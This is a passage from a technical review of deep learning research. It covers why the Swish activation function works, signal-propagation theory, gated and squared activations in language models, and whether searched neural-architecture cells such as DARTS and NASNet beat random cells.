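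The 2018 experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 5 layers, ReLU reached 94.0 per cent accuracy and Swish 94.5. With 30 layers, ReLU reached 96.5 per cent and Swish 97.1. With 40 layers, Swish still reached 97.1 per cent, but ReLU fell to 91.5. This agrees with the prediction, though both functions had to use the same learning rate, which may have suited Swish better than the deep ReLU networks. In the same paper, tanh networks with 40 or more layers did not train at all, which Hayou and colleagues attributed to vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the layers.

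A year later Hayou and colleagues tuned the learning rate and trained networks of 200 layers. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.6 per cent for ReLU, 97.2 for tanh and 97.6 for ELU, a hand-designed function that is linear for positive inputs and curves towards −1 for negative ones. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ReLU reached 36.6 per cent and tanh 44.1, while the paper gives both 45.8 and 47.8 for ELU. Networks initialized off the edge stayed at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The prediction about other smooth functions therefore held, and vanishing gradients do not keep tanh from training at this depth after all.

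The theory also passed a numerical test. Hayou and colleagues reasoned that $\beta_q$ should roughly equal the number of layers, which determines the best $\sigma_b$ for each depth. For tanh networks of three depths, the rule gave 0.071, 0.030 and 0.022, and a search over values 0.02 apart found 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02.

They even used the theory to improve Swish. Since $\beta_q$ is large when the curve has little curvature near zero, they added a term that cancels the second derivative there:

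$$x\,\sigma(x) + \frac{e^{-x^2} - 1}{4}.$$

A 70-layer network learned MNIST faster with the new function than with Swish. However, the added term also deepens the dip from 0.28 to about 0.50, so the result could also support the theory that the dip helps.

Starting on the edge is not enough either. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) compares tanh networks at different points along the edge and finds that some learn much worse than others because their units end up on the flat ends of the tanh curve, where the gradient is close to zero.

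All these tests used kinds of networks that people rarely build. Swish's gains in 2017 came from image networks that had normalization layers and, in many cases, shortcuts, both of which alter how signals travel through a network. When Hayou and colleagues added batch normalization to their 200-layer networks, ELU's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.6 to 93.4 per cent and tanh's fell to 10.7 per cent. They suggested that the first training step changes the normalization layers, which moves the network off the edge of chaos.

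The 2017 ImageNet results also fit this explanation poorly. If Swish won because it preserves information through many layers, it should have gained most in the deepest networks. It gained most on MobileNet and least on Inception-v4, which is much deeper. The networks differ in many other ways, so this does not refute the theory, but the theory does not explain Swish's largest gain.

### Activation functions designed from the theory

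If the theory correctly identifies what makes plain deep networks hard to train, it should be possible to design networks without that obstacle. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) attempted this with Deep Kernel Shaping, described in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. They objected that the edge of chaos fixes the behaviour of a single layer regardless of the network's depth. Their method instead starts from the correlation map of the whole network and works back to each layer.

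It takes any activation function $\varphi$ and replaces it with

$$\hat\varphi(x) = \gamma\,\big(\varphi(\alpha x + \beta) + \delta\big).$$

The four constants stay fixed during training and are chosen so that the variance stays at 1 and is insensitive to small errors, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and the slope of the whole network's correlation map at 1 is a modest number such as 1.5. In a plain network of 100 layers, each layer then has a slope of $1.5^{1/100}$, or about 1.004. SELU, a function designed to keep the signal's mean and variance steady, has a slope of about 1.07 per layer, which compounds to roughly 1,000 over 100 layers.

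A network can absorb all four constants into its weights and biases, so the constants affect only its training, as the doubled slope did in the toy search.

Martens and colleagues trained 101-layer networks on ImageNet without shortcuts or normalization. With K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss surface's curvature, these networks learned the training data as fast as a standard ResNet, which has both. They learned more slowly with ordinary gradient descent. With either optimizer, their accuracy on new photographs was a few points lower than the ResNet's. Results for 250-layer networks on CIFAR-10 were similar.

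In one experiment, they applied the method to twelve activation functions, including Swish, tanh, softplus and SELU. With K-FAC, all of them trained at a similar speed except ReLU, which was slower. The method can adjust ReLU in fewer ways, because scaling its input has the same effect as scaling its output. Even the logistic sigmoid, which usually performs very badly in deep networks, trained well after the adjustment. In these plain networks, Swish had no clear advantage over other smooth functions once each had a suitable scale and offset. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation of Swish's success based on the particular shape of its curve.

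ReLU's poor showing might seem to confirm that smoothness matters. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, found otherwise. They used leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope $\alpha$ for negative ones, and so keeps the corner. After rescaling, its correlation map is

$$C(c) = c + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\pi(1+\alpha^2)}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} - c \arccos c\Big).$$

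With $\alpha = 0$ this is the map for ReLU, and with $\alpha = 1$ the correlation never changes, but the network is linear. Zhang and colleagues choose $\alpha$ according to depth, so that two uncorrelated inputs produce outputs with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For 50 plain layers and a target of 0.9, $\alpha$ is roughly 0.4. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet after 90 passes through the data. The first two columns of results are for networks without shortcuts or normalization.

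| Layers | Optimizer | ReLU on the edge of chaos | Tailored leaky ReLU | Standard ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 50 | Gradient descent | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| 101 | Gradient descent | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |

With the better component that the theory had led to, the 50-layer plain network reached 76.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after training for twice as long with K-FAC, against 76.6 for the ResNet. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, no one had previously trained a deep network without shortcuts to such an accuracy.

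Leaky ReLU has a corner, though. When they tailored softplus and tanh by a similar method, the 50-layer networks reached 74.4 and 73.1 per cent with K-FAC, compared with 74.6 for leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU was also best or nearly best in most of their other comparisons. This fits the theory, because although the corner still makes the gap in the formula close as $1/l^2$, a larger $\alpha$ multiplies the gap by a constant, and at a depth of 50 or 100 the constant can matter more than the rate. The later experiments support the equations of Hayou and colleagues, but not the conclusion they drew from the rates in 2019 that smooth functions are better for deep networks.

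Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with the shortcuts restored. In 50-layer networks trained with gradient descent, the tailored function beat ReLU by 7.3 points without shortcuts. With shortcuts of three different strengths, its lead was 0.2, 2.1 and −0.2 points. Shortcuts preserve information by themselves, so the choice of activation function matters less. The same would be expected of Swish, which people mostly use in networks with shortcuts.

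*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) deals with the theory's assumption that layers are infinitely wide. Another gap matters more for current practice, because Martens and colleagues could not extend their method to self-attention, which language models use to relate words to one another.

### Smoothness and the quality of gradients

A second argument for smooth functions applies during training and does not depend on depth. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a weight can abruptly change the gradient. Lederer doubted that this matters, since in practice programmers set the derivative at zero to 0 and training works.

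*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea where gradients matter most. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training continually produces such images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It uses gradients both to find the harmful changes and to update the weights.

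In their key experiment, a ResNet-50 computed its outputs with ReLU as usual, but they replaced the jump in ReLU's gradient with the steep smooth curve $\sigma(10x)$. Robustness, measured as accuracy on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, rose from 33.0 to 34.5 per cent when only the attack used the smooth gradient, to 35.8 when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9 when both did. Since the finished networks all used ReLU, the gain can only have come from the gradients during training.

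The same experiments show that smoothness does not fully explain Swish's advantage. Robustness rose to 38.7 per cent when Xie and colleagues used the smooth function for the outputs as well as for the gradients, and to 42.3 per cent when they used Swish. Both functions are smooth, so smoothness cannot account for the 3.6-point difference. In ordinary training, smooth gradients raised the ReLU network's accuracy only from 76.8 to 77.0 per cent. An effect that small might explain Swish's 0.1-point lead on Inception-v4, but not its 2.2-point lead on MobileNet.

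Smoothness also makes networks more reproducible, a benefit that average accuracy does not measure. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, studied networks that share the same design, data and settings. Because large systems process training examples in a slightly random order, these networks can disagree about individual cases even if they are equally accurate overall. For a yes-or-no prediction, the researchers measured the disagreement between two networks as the average of $|p_1 - p_2|$, the difference between the probabilities they assign to "yes".

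Shamir and colleagues argue that the order of training examples affects the final network because ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. The jump may lock a unit into one state early in training, and the other units then adjust to that state. If this is right, a wider and gentler transition should make networks trained on different orders more similar. It did, but it usually reduced accuracy. On their data, the most accurate setting was also somewhat smooth, so the right amount of smoothing could beat ReLU on both accuracy and similarity between networks.

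They then designed SmeLU, which is 0 below $-\beta$, $x$ above $\beta$, and follows the parabola $(x+\beta)^2/(4\beta)$ in between. It never decreases, so it has no bump, yet its trade-off between accuracy and agreement matched or beat that of Swish and similar curves. A later study of commercial recommendation systems, *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022), found that the benefit disappears if the networks start from very different weights or if the order of examples varies too much. That fits an explanation in which small disturbances make similar networks diverge. But the 2017 search scored functions only on accuracy, so better agreement between runs cannot be why it selected Swish.

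Later searches provide more support for smoothness than for the bump. Bingham's monotonic arctan(x)·min(x, 0) is zero for positive inputs and rises to the left, like a mirror image of ReLU. Just below zero it behaves like $x^2$, so it has no corner. The same is true of tanh(x)·min(x, 0), which his search found on CIFAR-10 and which also beat ReLU and Swish on another network and CIFAR-100. A new search in that second setting found a still better function, σ(x)·erf(x), which does have a bump (erf is another S-shaped curve). Bingham concluded that functions specialized for a network and task outperform general ones. If so, there may be no single property that makes an activation function good.

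### Gated and squared functions in language models

Language models provided a harder test, because they are where most of the computing power went after 2020. They are built from Transformers, which alternate self-attention with feed-forward layers. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix: $\varphi(xW_1)W_2$. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced this with a gated version,

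$$\big(\varphi(xW) \odot xV\big)\,W_2,$$

in which $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $\varphi$ is Swish, the layer is called SwiGLU. Swish multiplies a signal by a function of that same signal, whereas SwiGLU multiplies it by a function of a different one. Shazeer made the gated layers narrower by a third, so that the number of weights stayed the same.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a much wider study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They put dozens of published changes to the Transformer into one codebase and found that most did not help, but the gated layers did. The table shows the loss at the end of pretraining in both studies. Lower is better, and the two columns are not comparable.

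| Feed-forward layer | Shazeer | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Softplus | not tested | 1.850 |
| ELU | not tested | 1.932 |
| Gated, no activation function | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| Gated ReLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| Gated GELU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| Gated Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Without the gate, Swish does slightly worse than ReLU in both studies. The bump and smoothness explanations would both suggest the opposite. ELU, which performed best in Hayou and colleagues' 200-layer networks, has the highest loss in the table. Signal propagation theory does not strictly apply to Transformers, which have shortcuts and normalization, and the result confirms that its recommendations do not carry over to them.

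With the gate, Swish does beat ReLU, by 0.009 in Shazeer's runs and 0.014 in Narang and colleagues'. Yet a gated layer with no activation function achieves more than two thirds of SwiGLU's improvement over plain ReLU, so most of the benefit comes from multiplying two signals. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gated layers' success, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Narang and colleagues cautioned that many of the changes they found helpful had been developed in the same codebase they were using.

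An automated search soon reached a related result. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used an evolutionary program to modify the basic operations of a Transformer and scored the variants by their performance as small language models. One of the two most useful changes was to square the output of ReLU, giving $\max(x, 0)^2$. With both changes, a model of 1.9 billion parameters matched a standard Transformer's performance on new tasks with about a third of the training compute.

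Squared ReLU has no bump, which counts against that explanation again. It does have a continuous derivative, so it agrees with the smoothness explanation, as far as that goes. Unlike ReLU and Swish, it does not level off to a slope of 1 but grows ever more steeply. By the theory of signal propagation it should be a disaster in a plain network. The variance recursion with $\sigma_b = 0$ becomes

$$q_{l+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\sigma_w^2\, q_l^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q_{l+1}}{q^*} = \left(\frac{q_l}{q^*}\right)^2,$$

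where $q^*$ is the variance that would stay constant. A signal that starts 1 per cent above $q^*$ is more than 20,000 times too strong after ten layers. In a Transformer the normalization layers reset the scale before this can happen, so the search was free to choose a function that the theory would have ruled out.

So and colleagues pointed out that a gated ReLU layer becomes squared ReLU when its two matrices $W$ and $V$ are equal. The best functions from a hand-made comparison and an automated search therefore both use multiplication. This is a more promising explanation than the bump, because it applies to several functions and distinguishes them from similar functions that performed worse. But it was proposed after both results, and it does not explain why products should help a language model.

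Researchers have also returned to plain ReLU to save computation. ReLU sets many outputs to exactly zero, and a computer can skip the calculations that depend on them, while Swish almost never outputs zero. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) trained versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter language model from scratch with different members of the Swish family, $x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, from β = 1 through GELU-like and steeper curves to ReLU. Accuracy hardly changed. By converting existing models to ReLU, they cut the computation needed to run them by up to a factor of three. As β increases, the bump shrinks and the transition sharpens, until ReLU has neither the bump nor the smoothness. The experiment therefore comes close to testing both explanations by removal, and neither property made much difference in a large language model.

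Developers have nonetheless mostly kept SwiGLU. Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it, according to their technical reports. Google's Gemma models use gated GELU, and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models use squared ReLU. The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish which activation functions they use.

Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, uses a newer function, xIELU. Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, designed it by choosing its slope and then integrating. For positive inputs the slope rises steadily, as in squared ReLU. For negative inputs the slope can fall below zero, as it does in Swish's dip. In models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, xIELU gave better predictions than SwiGLU and squared ReLU for the same compute. The comparison doesn't show whether a dip helps, because xIELU differs from squared ReLU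 in both its negative half and its trainable constants.

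## Searched cells and the random cells that matched them (2017–2020)

Researchers disagreed about which features of Swish mattered, even though it is only one line of algebra. A searched cell results from dozens of separate choices, so far more features could explain its performance. In 2019 several groups asked the more basic question of whether the famous searched cells were any better than cells drawn at random.

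### The cell as a search space

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, designed the search space that later searches adopted with small changes. Searching directly on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they searched for a cell on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and built larger networks for ImageNet by stacking more copies of it. All copies have the same structure, but each learns its own weights. A network contains normal cells, which keep the height and width of the image data, and reduction cells, which halve them.

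A cell is a graph whose two input nodes hold the outputs of the two preceding cells. Each intermediate node applies an operation to each of two earlier nodes and combines the results. An output node then concatenates the outputs of the intermediate nodes. In the 2017 search, a cell had five intermediate nodes, and each required five choices: two sources, two operations, and whether to add or concatenate the results. The two kinds of cell together required 50 choices.

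People fixed everything else, including the number of inputs to each node (two), how the cells stack, and where the network gets wider. They also chose the 13 operations available to the search, picking ones that were already common in hand-designed networks.

### Four searches and their costs

Zoph and colleagues searched for cells using a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as in the search for Swish. The search ran on 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. A large network built from the best cell, NASNet-A, reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. An unpublished hand-designed network had the same accuracy but needed almost twice as many calculations.

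*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with an evolutionary program that changes good cells at random and favours younger cells over older ones. Its AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when scaled up.

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which reduced the computation needed for the search by a factor of thousands. ENAS treats every candidate as part of one large graph whose weights all candidates share, so a new candidate starts with weights that others have already trained. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) also keeps a single set of weights, but it chooses the cell by gradient descent.

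The table shows how much compute each search used and the results of small networks built from the cells. The number after ± is a standard deviation, here and below.

| Cell | Search method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet, phone-sized network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65 | 74.0 |
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 3,150 | 2.55 ± 0.05 | 74.0 |
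| ENAS | reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89 | not given |
| DARTS | gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | 2.76 ± 0.09 | 73.3 |

### How DARTS turns a choice into a mixture

A DARTS cell has four intermediate nodes. During the search, each of them adds up data from all earlier nodes:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

Every connection has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions and two are pooling. The identity passes data on unchanged, and "zero" means that there is no connection. Picking one of eight is an all-or-nothing decision, whereas gradient descent needs quantities that can change a little at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore run all eight operations at once and take a weighted average, called a softmax mixture:

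$$\bar o^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\; o(x).$$

The numbers α all start at zero, which gives each operation a weight of one eighth in the mixture. Raising α for one operation increases its weight and decreases the weights of the others.

The search now has two sets of numbers to adjust, the network's weights $w$ and the mixture numbers α. Liu and colleagues treat this as the same two-level problem as any architecture search, with an inner search for the best weights and an outer one for α. Because α varies continuously, the validation loss has a gradient with respect to it. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the whole network after every small change in α. DARTS takes a single training step of size ξ instead and follows the gradient

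$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big).$$

The program alternates between updating α on one half of the training photographs and taking an ordinary step for $w$ on the other half. Setting ξ to zero treats the current weights as already optimal, which takes less computation, but the cell it produced had an error of 3.00 per cent instead of 2.76. The error was higher still, at 4.16 per cent, when Liu and colleagues adjusted α and $w$ together on all the photographs. They suspected that α had overfitted.

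At the end of the search, the program turns the mixture into an ordinary cell. For each intermediate node, it finds the strongest operation other than zero on each incoming connection, keeps the two strongest of these and deletes everything else. If one operation has α = 1 and the other seven have α = 0, its share is $e/(e+7) \approx 0.28$, so keeping it alone removes 72 per cent of the mixture on that connection. The last intermediate node also loses three of its five connections. The search never runs the resulting cell by itself, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this mismatch between the mixture and the final cell may do harm.

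The researchers ran the search four times, trained the four resulting cells briefly and kept the best. They then trained that cell from new random weights in a larger network.

Neither Zoph and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues gave much of a reason for the shape of their cells. Zoph and colleagues noticed that their best cell had many separable convolutions (a low-computation kind that filters each channel separately before mixing them) and more branches than hand-designed networks, but did not say why either should help. Liu and colleagues printed their cells as diagrams and explained why the search was fast.

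Zoph and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random search in the NASNet space. After brief training, the best cell from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point better than the best random cell, but they called random search "a difficult baseline to beat". Liu and colleagues reported 2.76 per cent error for DARTS and 3.29 per cent for the best of 24 random cells. They took the decent random result as a sign that the design of the search space is important.

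### Random search with an equal budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, thought these random baselines were too weak because most had tried only a handful of cells. They tested two stronger ones in the DARTS space. The first trains many random cells for a short time, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and so on. It went through more than 700 cells in nine GPU-days. The second shares weights among cells, as ENAS and DARTS do, but without guiding the search. It updates the weights of one randomly drawn cell at each training step, then uses the shared weights to score thousands of random cells and keeps the best.

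They trained each final cell with ten seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights. Random search gave an error of 3.03 ± 0.13 per cent on CIFAR-10 with early stopping and 2.85 ± 0.08 per cent with shared weights. Their own rerun of DARTS gave 2.78 ± 0.12 per cent.

The gap between the last two is 0.07 points. To see how much that means, compare it with the variation between seeds. If one trains each cell once, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of

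$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.08^2} \approx 0.144,$$

which is twice the gap. Assuming normal variation, the random cell would come out ahead in about 31 per cent of such comparisons. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the uncertainty to $0.144/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.046$. The gap is then about 1.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce more than one time in ten. To bring it to two standard errors, one would need about 17 runs of each cell. At 1.5 GPU-days per run, that is about 50 GPU-days to check the result of a search that took four.

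More seeds would show only which of these two cells is better. Comparing the methods also requires repeating the search. Li and Talwalkar ran their random search six times and got cells with average errors between 2.85 and 3.00 per cent. The published DARTS cell and their own DARTS cell both had lower errors than all six, so DARTS may have a real lead of about 0.15 points. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned their random search, and its cells' average error fell from 3.45 per cent with the initial settings to 3.03 per cent with the final ones.

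Random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS on a second benchmark, predicting words in English text, but a repeat with other seeds did slightly worse.

### Single random cells

Random search still involves selection, because it keeps the best of many cells. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used a weaker baseline with no selection. They ran each search method ten times and compared the ten resulting cells with ten cells drawn at random, one per seed. Besides ENAS and DARTS, they tested NAO, which trains a network to predict how well a cell will do. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where higher is better, and perplexity on English text, where lower is better. The p-values are for the difference between each method's cells and the random cells.

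| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | p | Perplexity on text | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 0.73 |
| DARTS | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 0.20 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 0.62 |
| NAO | 96.86 ± 0.17 | below 0.01 | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 0.02 |
| Random cells | 96.44 ± 0.19 | | 60.13 ± 0.65 | |

Yu and colleagues concluded that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. This holds for text, where NAO was significantly worse than random sampling. It is too strong for photographs, because ENAS and NAO beat random cells by the paper's own tests, though by less than half a percentage point. Their DARTS result is lower than the published 97.24 per cent partly because they averaged over ten searches, while Liu and colleagues had reported the best of four.

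They traced the weakness of the searches to weight sharing, using a benchmark of 423,624 small cells whose true accuracies other researchers had already measured. The ranking by shared weights had a Kendall's tau of 0.195 with the true ranking, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ignoring ties, this means that shared weights put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

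They then had ENAS and NAO learn from true accuracies instead of the unreliable scores. ENAS's chance of beating random search with the same budget rose from 7 to 90 per cent, and NAO's rose from 62 to 92 per cent. This supports their explanation of why the low-compute searches did poorly, and shows that guided search can work if the scores are reliable.

Weight sharing can help or hurt a search, depending on which cells it overrates. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) describes one space where it overrated cells with shortcuts. Those cells were in fact better on average, so the bias made the search efficient. In another space the overrated cells were mostly poor, and the search guided by shared weights did worse than random search early on.

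### The training recipe

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five sets of photographs. For each combination, they trained eight searched cells and eight random cells from the method's own space with the method's own training code. They measured the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{searched}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}.$$

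On CIFAR-10, the gain of searched cells over random ones ranged from −0.48 to 0.74 per cent, with DARTS at 0.32. Across all 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched cells did worse than the random ones 13 times. Only P-DARTS beat the random cells on all five datasets, and its designers had added a rule of their own that limits the number of shortcuts in a cell.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the accuracy of random cells varied between different methods' papers by more than any search improved on it, and they suspected that the training recipe was responsible. To test this, they trained eight random DARTS cells with ten recipes. The simplest was plain training for 600 passes through the data. The fullest ran for 1,500 passes and added several tricks, such as dropping random paths through the cell or distorting the training images. Accuracy rose by more than three points, whereas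 the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random cells reached 98.15 per cent, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

The fullest recipe also made the network wider, which is a change of architecture. Still, the earlier papers had contained similar evidence. Zoph and colleagues reported that NASNet-A's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.41 to 2.65 per cent when they added cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image. That 0.76-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst cells in the table of four searches.

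Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random cells from the DARTS space in the standard way. The cells' mean accuracy was 97.03 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 and a range from 96.18 to 97.56. The published DARTS cell, at 97.24 per cent, was the best of four. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of four random cells will on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, or 97.27 per cent. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two laboratories, and results vary between laboratories. For example, Yu and colleagues' random cells came from the same space but averaged 96.4 per cent.

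In another experiment, 32 cells were each trained twice with different seeds. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, and tau between the two rankings was only 0.48. A ranking of cells in this space based on a single run therefore depends largely on the seeds.

The last experiment is relevant to what Zoph and colleagues had noticed about their cell. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor search space that replaced separable convolutions with plain ones of up to 11 × 11 pixels. Across 56 random cells, accuracy was only 0.18 points lower than in the DARTS space. Separable convolutions therefore explain little of these networks' accuracy, though the extra weights in plain convolutions may have made up for some of the loss.

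### Random wiring

All these random cells follow the rules that people had written for the search space. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, dropped most of those rules. They generated whole graphs of 32 nodes with three standard methods from graph theory and turned them into networks. Every node takes a weighted sum of any number of inputs, then applies ReLU, a convolution and a normalization layer.

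The best method was the Watts–Strogatz model, which arranges the nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours, and then moves each link to a random place with probability 0.75. Xie and colleagues trained five such networks and reported their average accuracy rather than the best. On ImageNet, within the usual limit for phone-sized networks, the average was 74.7 ± 0.25 per cent. Under the same limit, the three NASNet cells had reached between 72.5 and 74.0 per cent, and Xie and colleagues listed DARTS at 73.1. Only one searched cell, AmoebaNet-C, did better than the random networks, at 75.7.

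Large networks built from searched cells were about one point more accurate than large random networks (82.7 per cent for NASNet-A against 81.6 ± 0.13), but the random networks needed a third fewer calculations and trained for less than half as long.

Wiring does affect accuracy, but a network's accuracy depended much more on which generator produced it than on which particular graph came out. One setting of another graph model, Barabási–Albert, averaged about three points lower than the best Watts–Strogatz setting, while networks from the same generator usually varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Watts–Strogatz rings without any random links were also less accurate than their rewired versions. Xie and colleagues argue that the generator matters more in cell searches too, and that human design has moved from the network to the rules that generate networks.

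### Explaining a difference that is not there

If random cells from the same space do as well as the searched cell, there is no advantage to explain. Most of the 214 random cells lack the DARTS cell's exact structure, yet they score within a few tenths of a point of it, and changing the seed can produce a difference that large. Nothing in the published results contradicts the idea that the DARTS cell succeeds because of its mix of operations or its short paths, but these features could account for an advantage of at most a few tenths of a point.

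The fact that random cells matched searched ones does not affect explanations of why a search selects certain cells, because a search can strongly prefer a feature that does not improve final accuracy. For example, Shu, Wang and Cai found in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that popular searched cells tend to be wide and shallow but may not generalize better than random variants. The random baselines also do not affect explanations of why the whole search space is good, and they make those explanations more interesting.

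Defenders of architecture search can reply that random cells do well because people had already built good design into the space. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) makes this point about the random baselines, and Yu and colleagues accept it. The reply is correct, as the benchmark of 423,624 cells illustrates. That benchmark contains many bad cells, and the average cell scored 90.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.8, while the best scored 95.1. ENAS averaged 93.5 per cent there once it had reliable scores. But the reply also weakens the case for search, because it credits the accuracy of NASNet and DARTS mainly to the people who designed the space.

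Defenders of automated search can also point to its results under hardware limits. In 2017, NASNet-A reached 74.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with about 570 million multiplications and additions per image, compared with 70.9 per cent for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. This was a real gain for anyone who wanted to run a classifier on a phone, but the hand-designed MobileNet v2 and ShuffleNet v2 soon reached 74.7 and 74.9 per cent. AmoebaNet-C's lead over the randomly wired networks is harder to dismiss, since it is a full point, four times the spread among them. ProxylessNAS, a later search, had an error of only 2.08 per cent on CIFAR-10, but it used a different search space and a larger network, so Li and Talwalkar could not tell how much of its lead came from the search.

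Engineers usually have a target for how fast a network must run, and a fair test compares such searches with random networks that meet the same target. Few random candidates come close to it, so *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) uses a random baseline that discards every candidate whose running time is more than a millisecond off. Training 15 to 30 of the remaining candidates takes about as much compute as one run of the guided search.

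Researchers still use random baselines. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an automated planner defines the search space, with 10 to 20 slots and several alternatives for each. One control experiment starts the evolutionary search from 16 random designs instead of the planner's suggestion and its variants.

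## Why searches chose wide, shallow cells (2019–2022)

The random baselines did not explain why the searches chose the cells they did. To find the reason, Shu and colleagues first compared the connections in popular cells, ignoring the operations.

### Width and depth

The depth of a cell is the number of connections on the longest path from an input node to the output node. Its width measures how much of the cell works directly on the inputs. An intermediate node counts in full if both its sources are input nodes, and half if only one is. If every node has c channels, the widest cell with four intermediate nodes has width 4c and depth 2, because all four take both their sources from the input nodes. The DARTS cell has width 3.5c and depth 3, because seven of the eight connections into its intermediate nodes start at an input node and the other starts at an intermediate node.

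The table shows five popular cells. SNAS is another gradient-based search.

| Cell | Width | Depth | Largest possible width | Smallest possible depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 5c | 2 | 5c | 2 |
| ENAS | 5c | 2 | 5c | 2 |
| AmoebaNet | 4c | 4 | 5c | 2 |
| DARTS | 3.5c | 3 | 4c | 2 |
| SNAS | 4c | 2 | 4c | 2 |

This pattern is probably not due to chance. In the DARTS space, the first intermediate node has to use both inputs, and the second, third and fourth have 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of sources. That makes 180 wirings, of which only 13 have a width of 3.5c or more, and only one has a width of 4c.

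But the pattern has exceptions. AmoebaNet's cell is wide but not especially shallow. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020), which covers many more search runs, reports that DARTS generally combined a shallow reduction cell with a deeper normal cell. The best architecture in that study had cells of depth 4.

### Fast learners

Shu and colleagues suspected that searches chose these cells because they learn quickly. The search behind AmoebaNet trained each candidate for only a few passes through the data, and DARTS and ENAS compare operations while the shared weights are still changing, so a cell that learns quickly can rank above a slower one that would have ended up more accurate.

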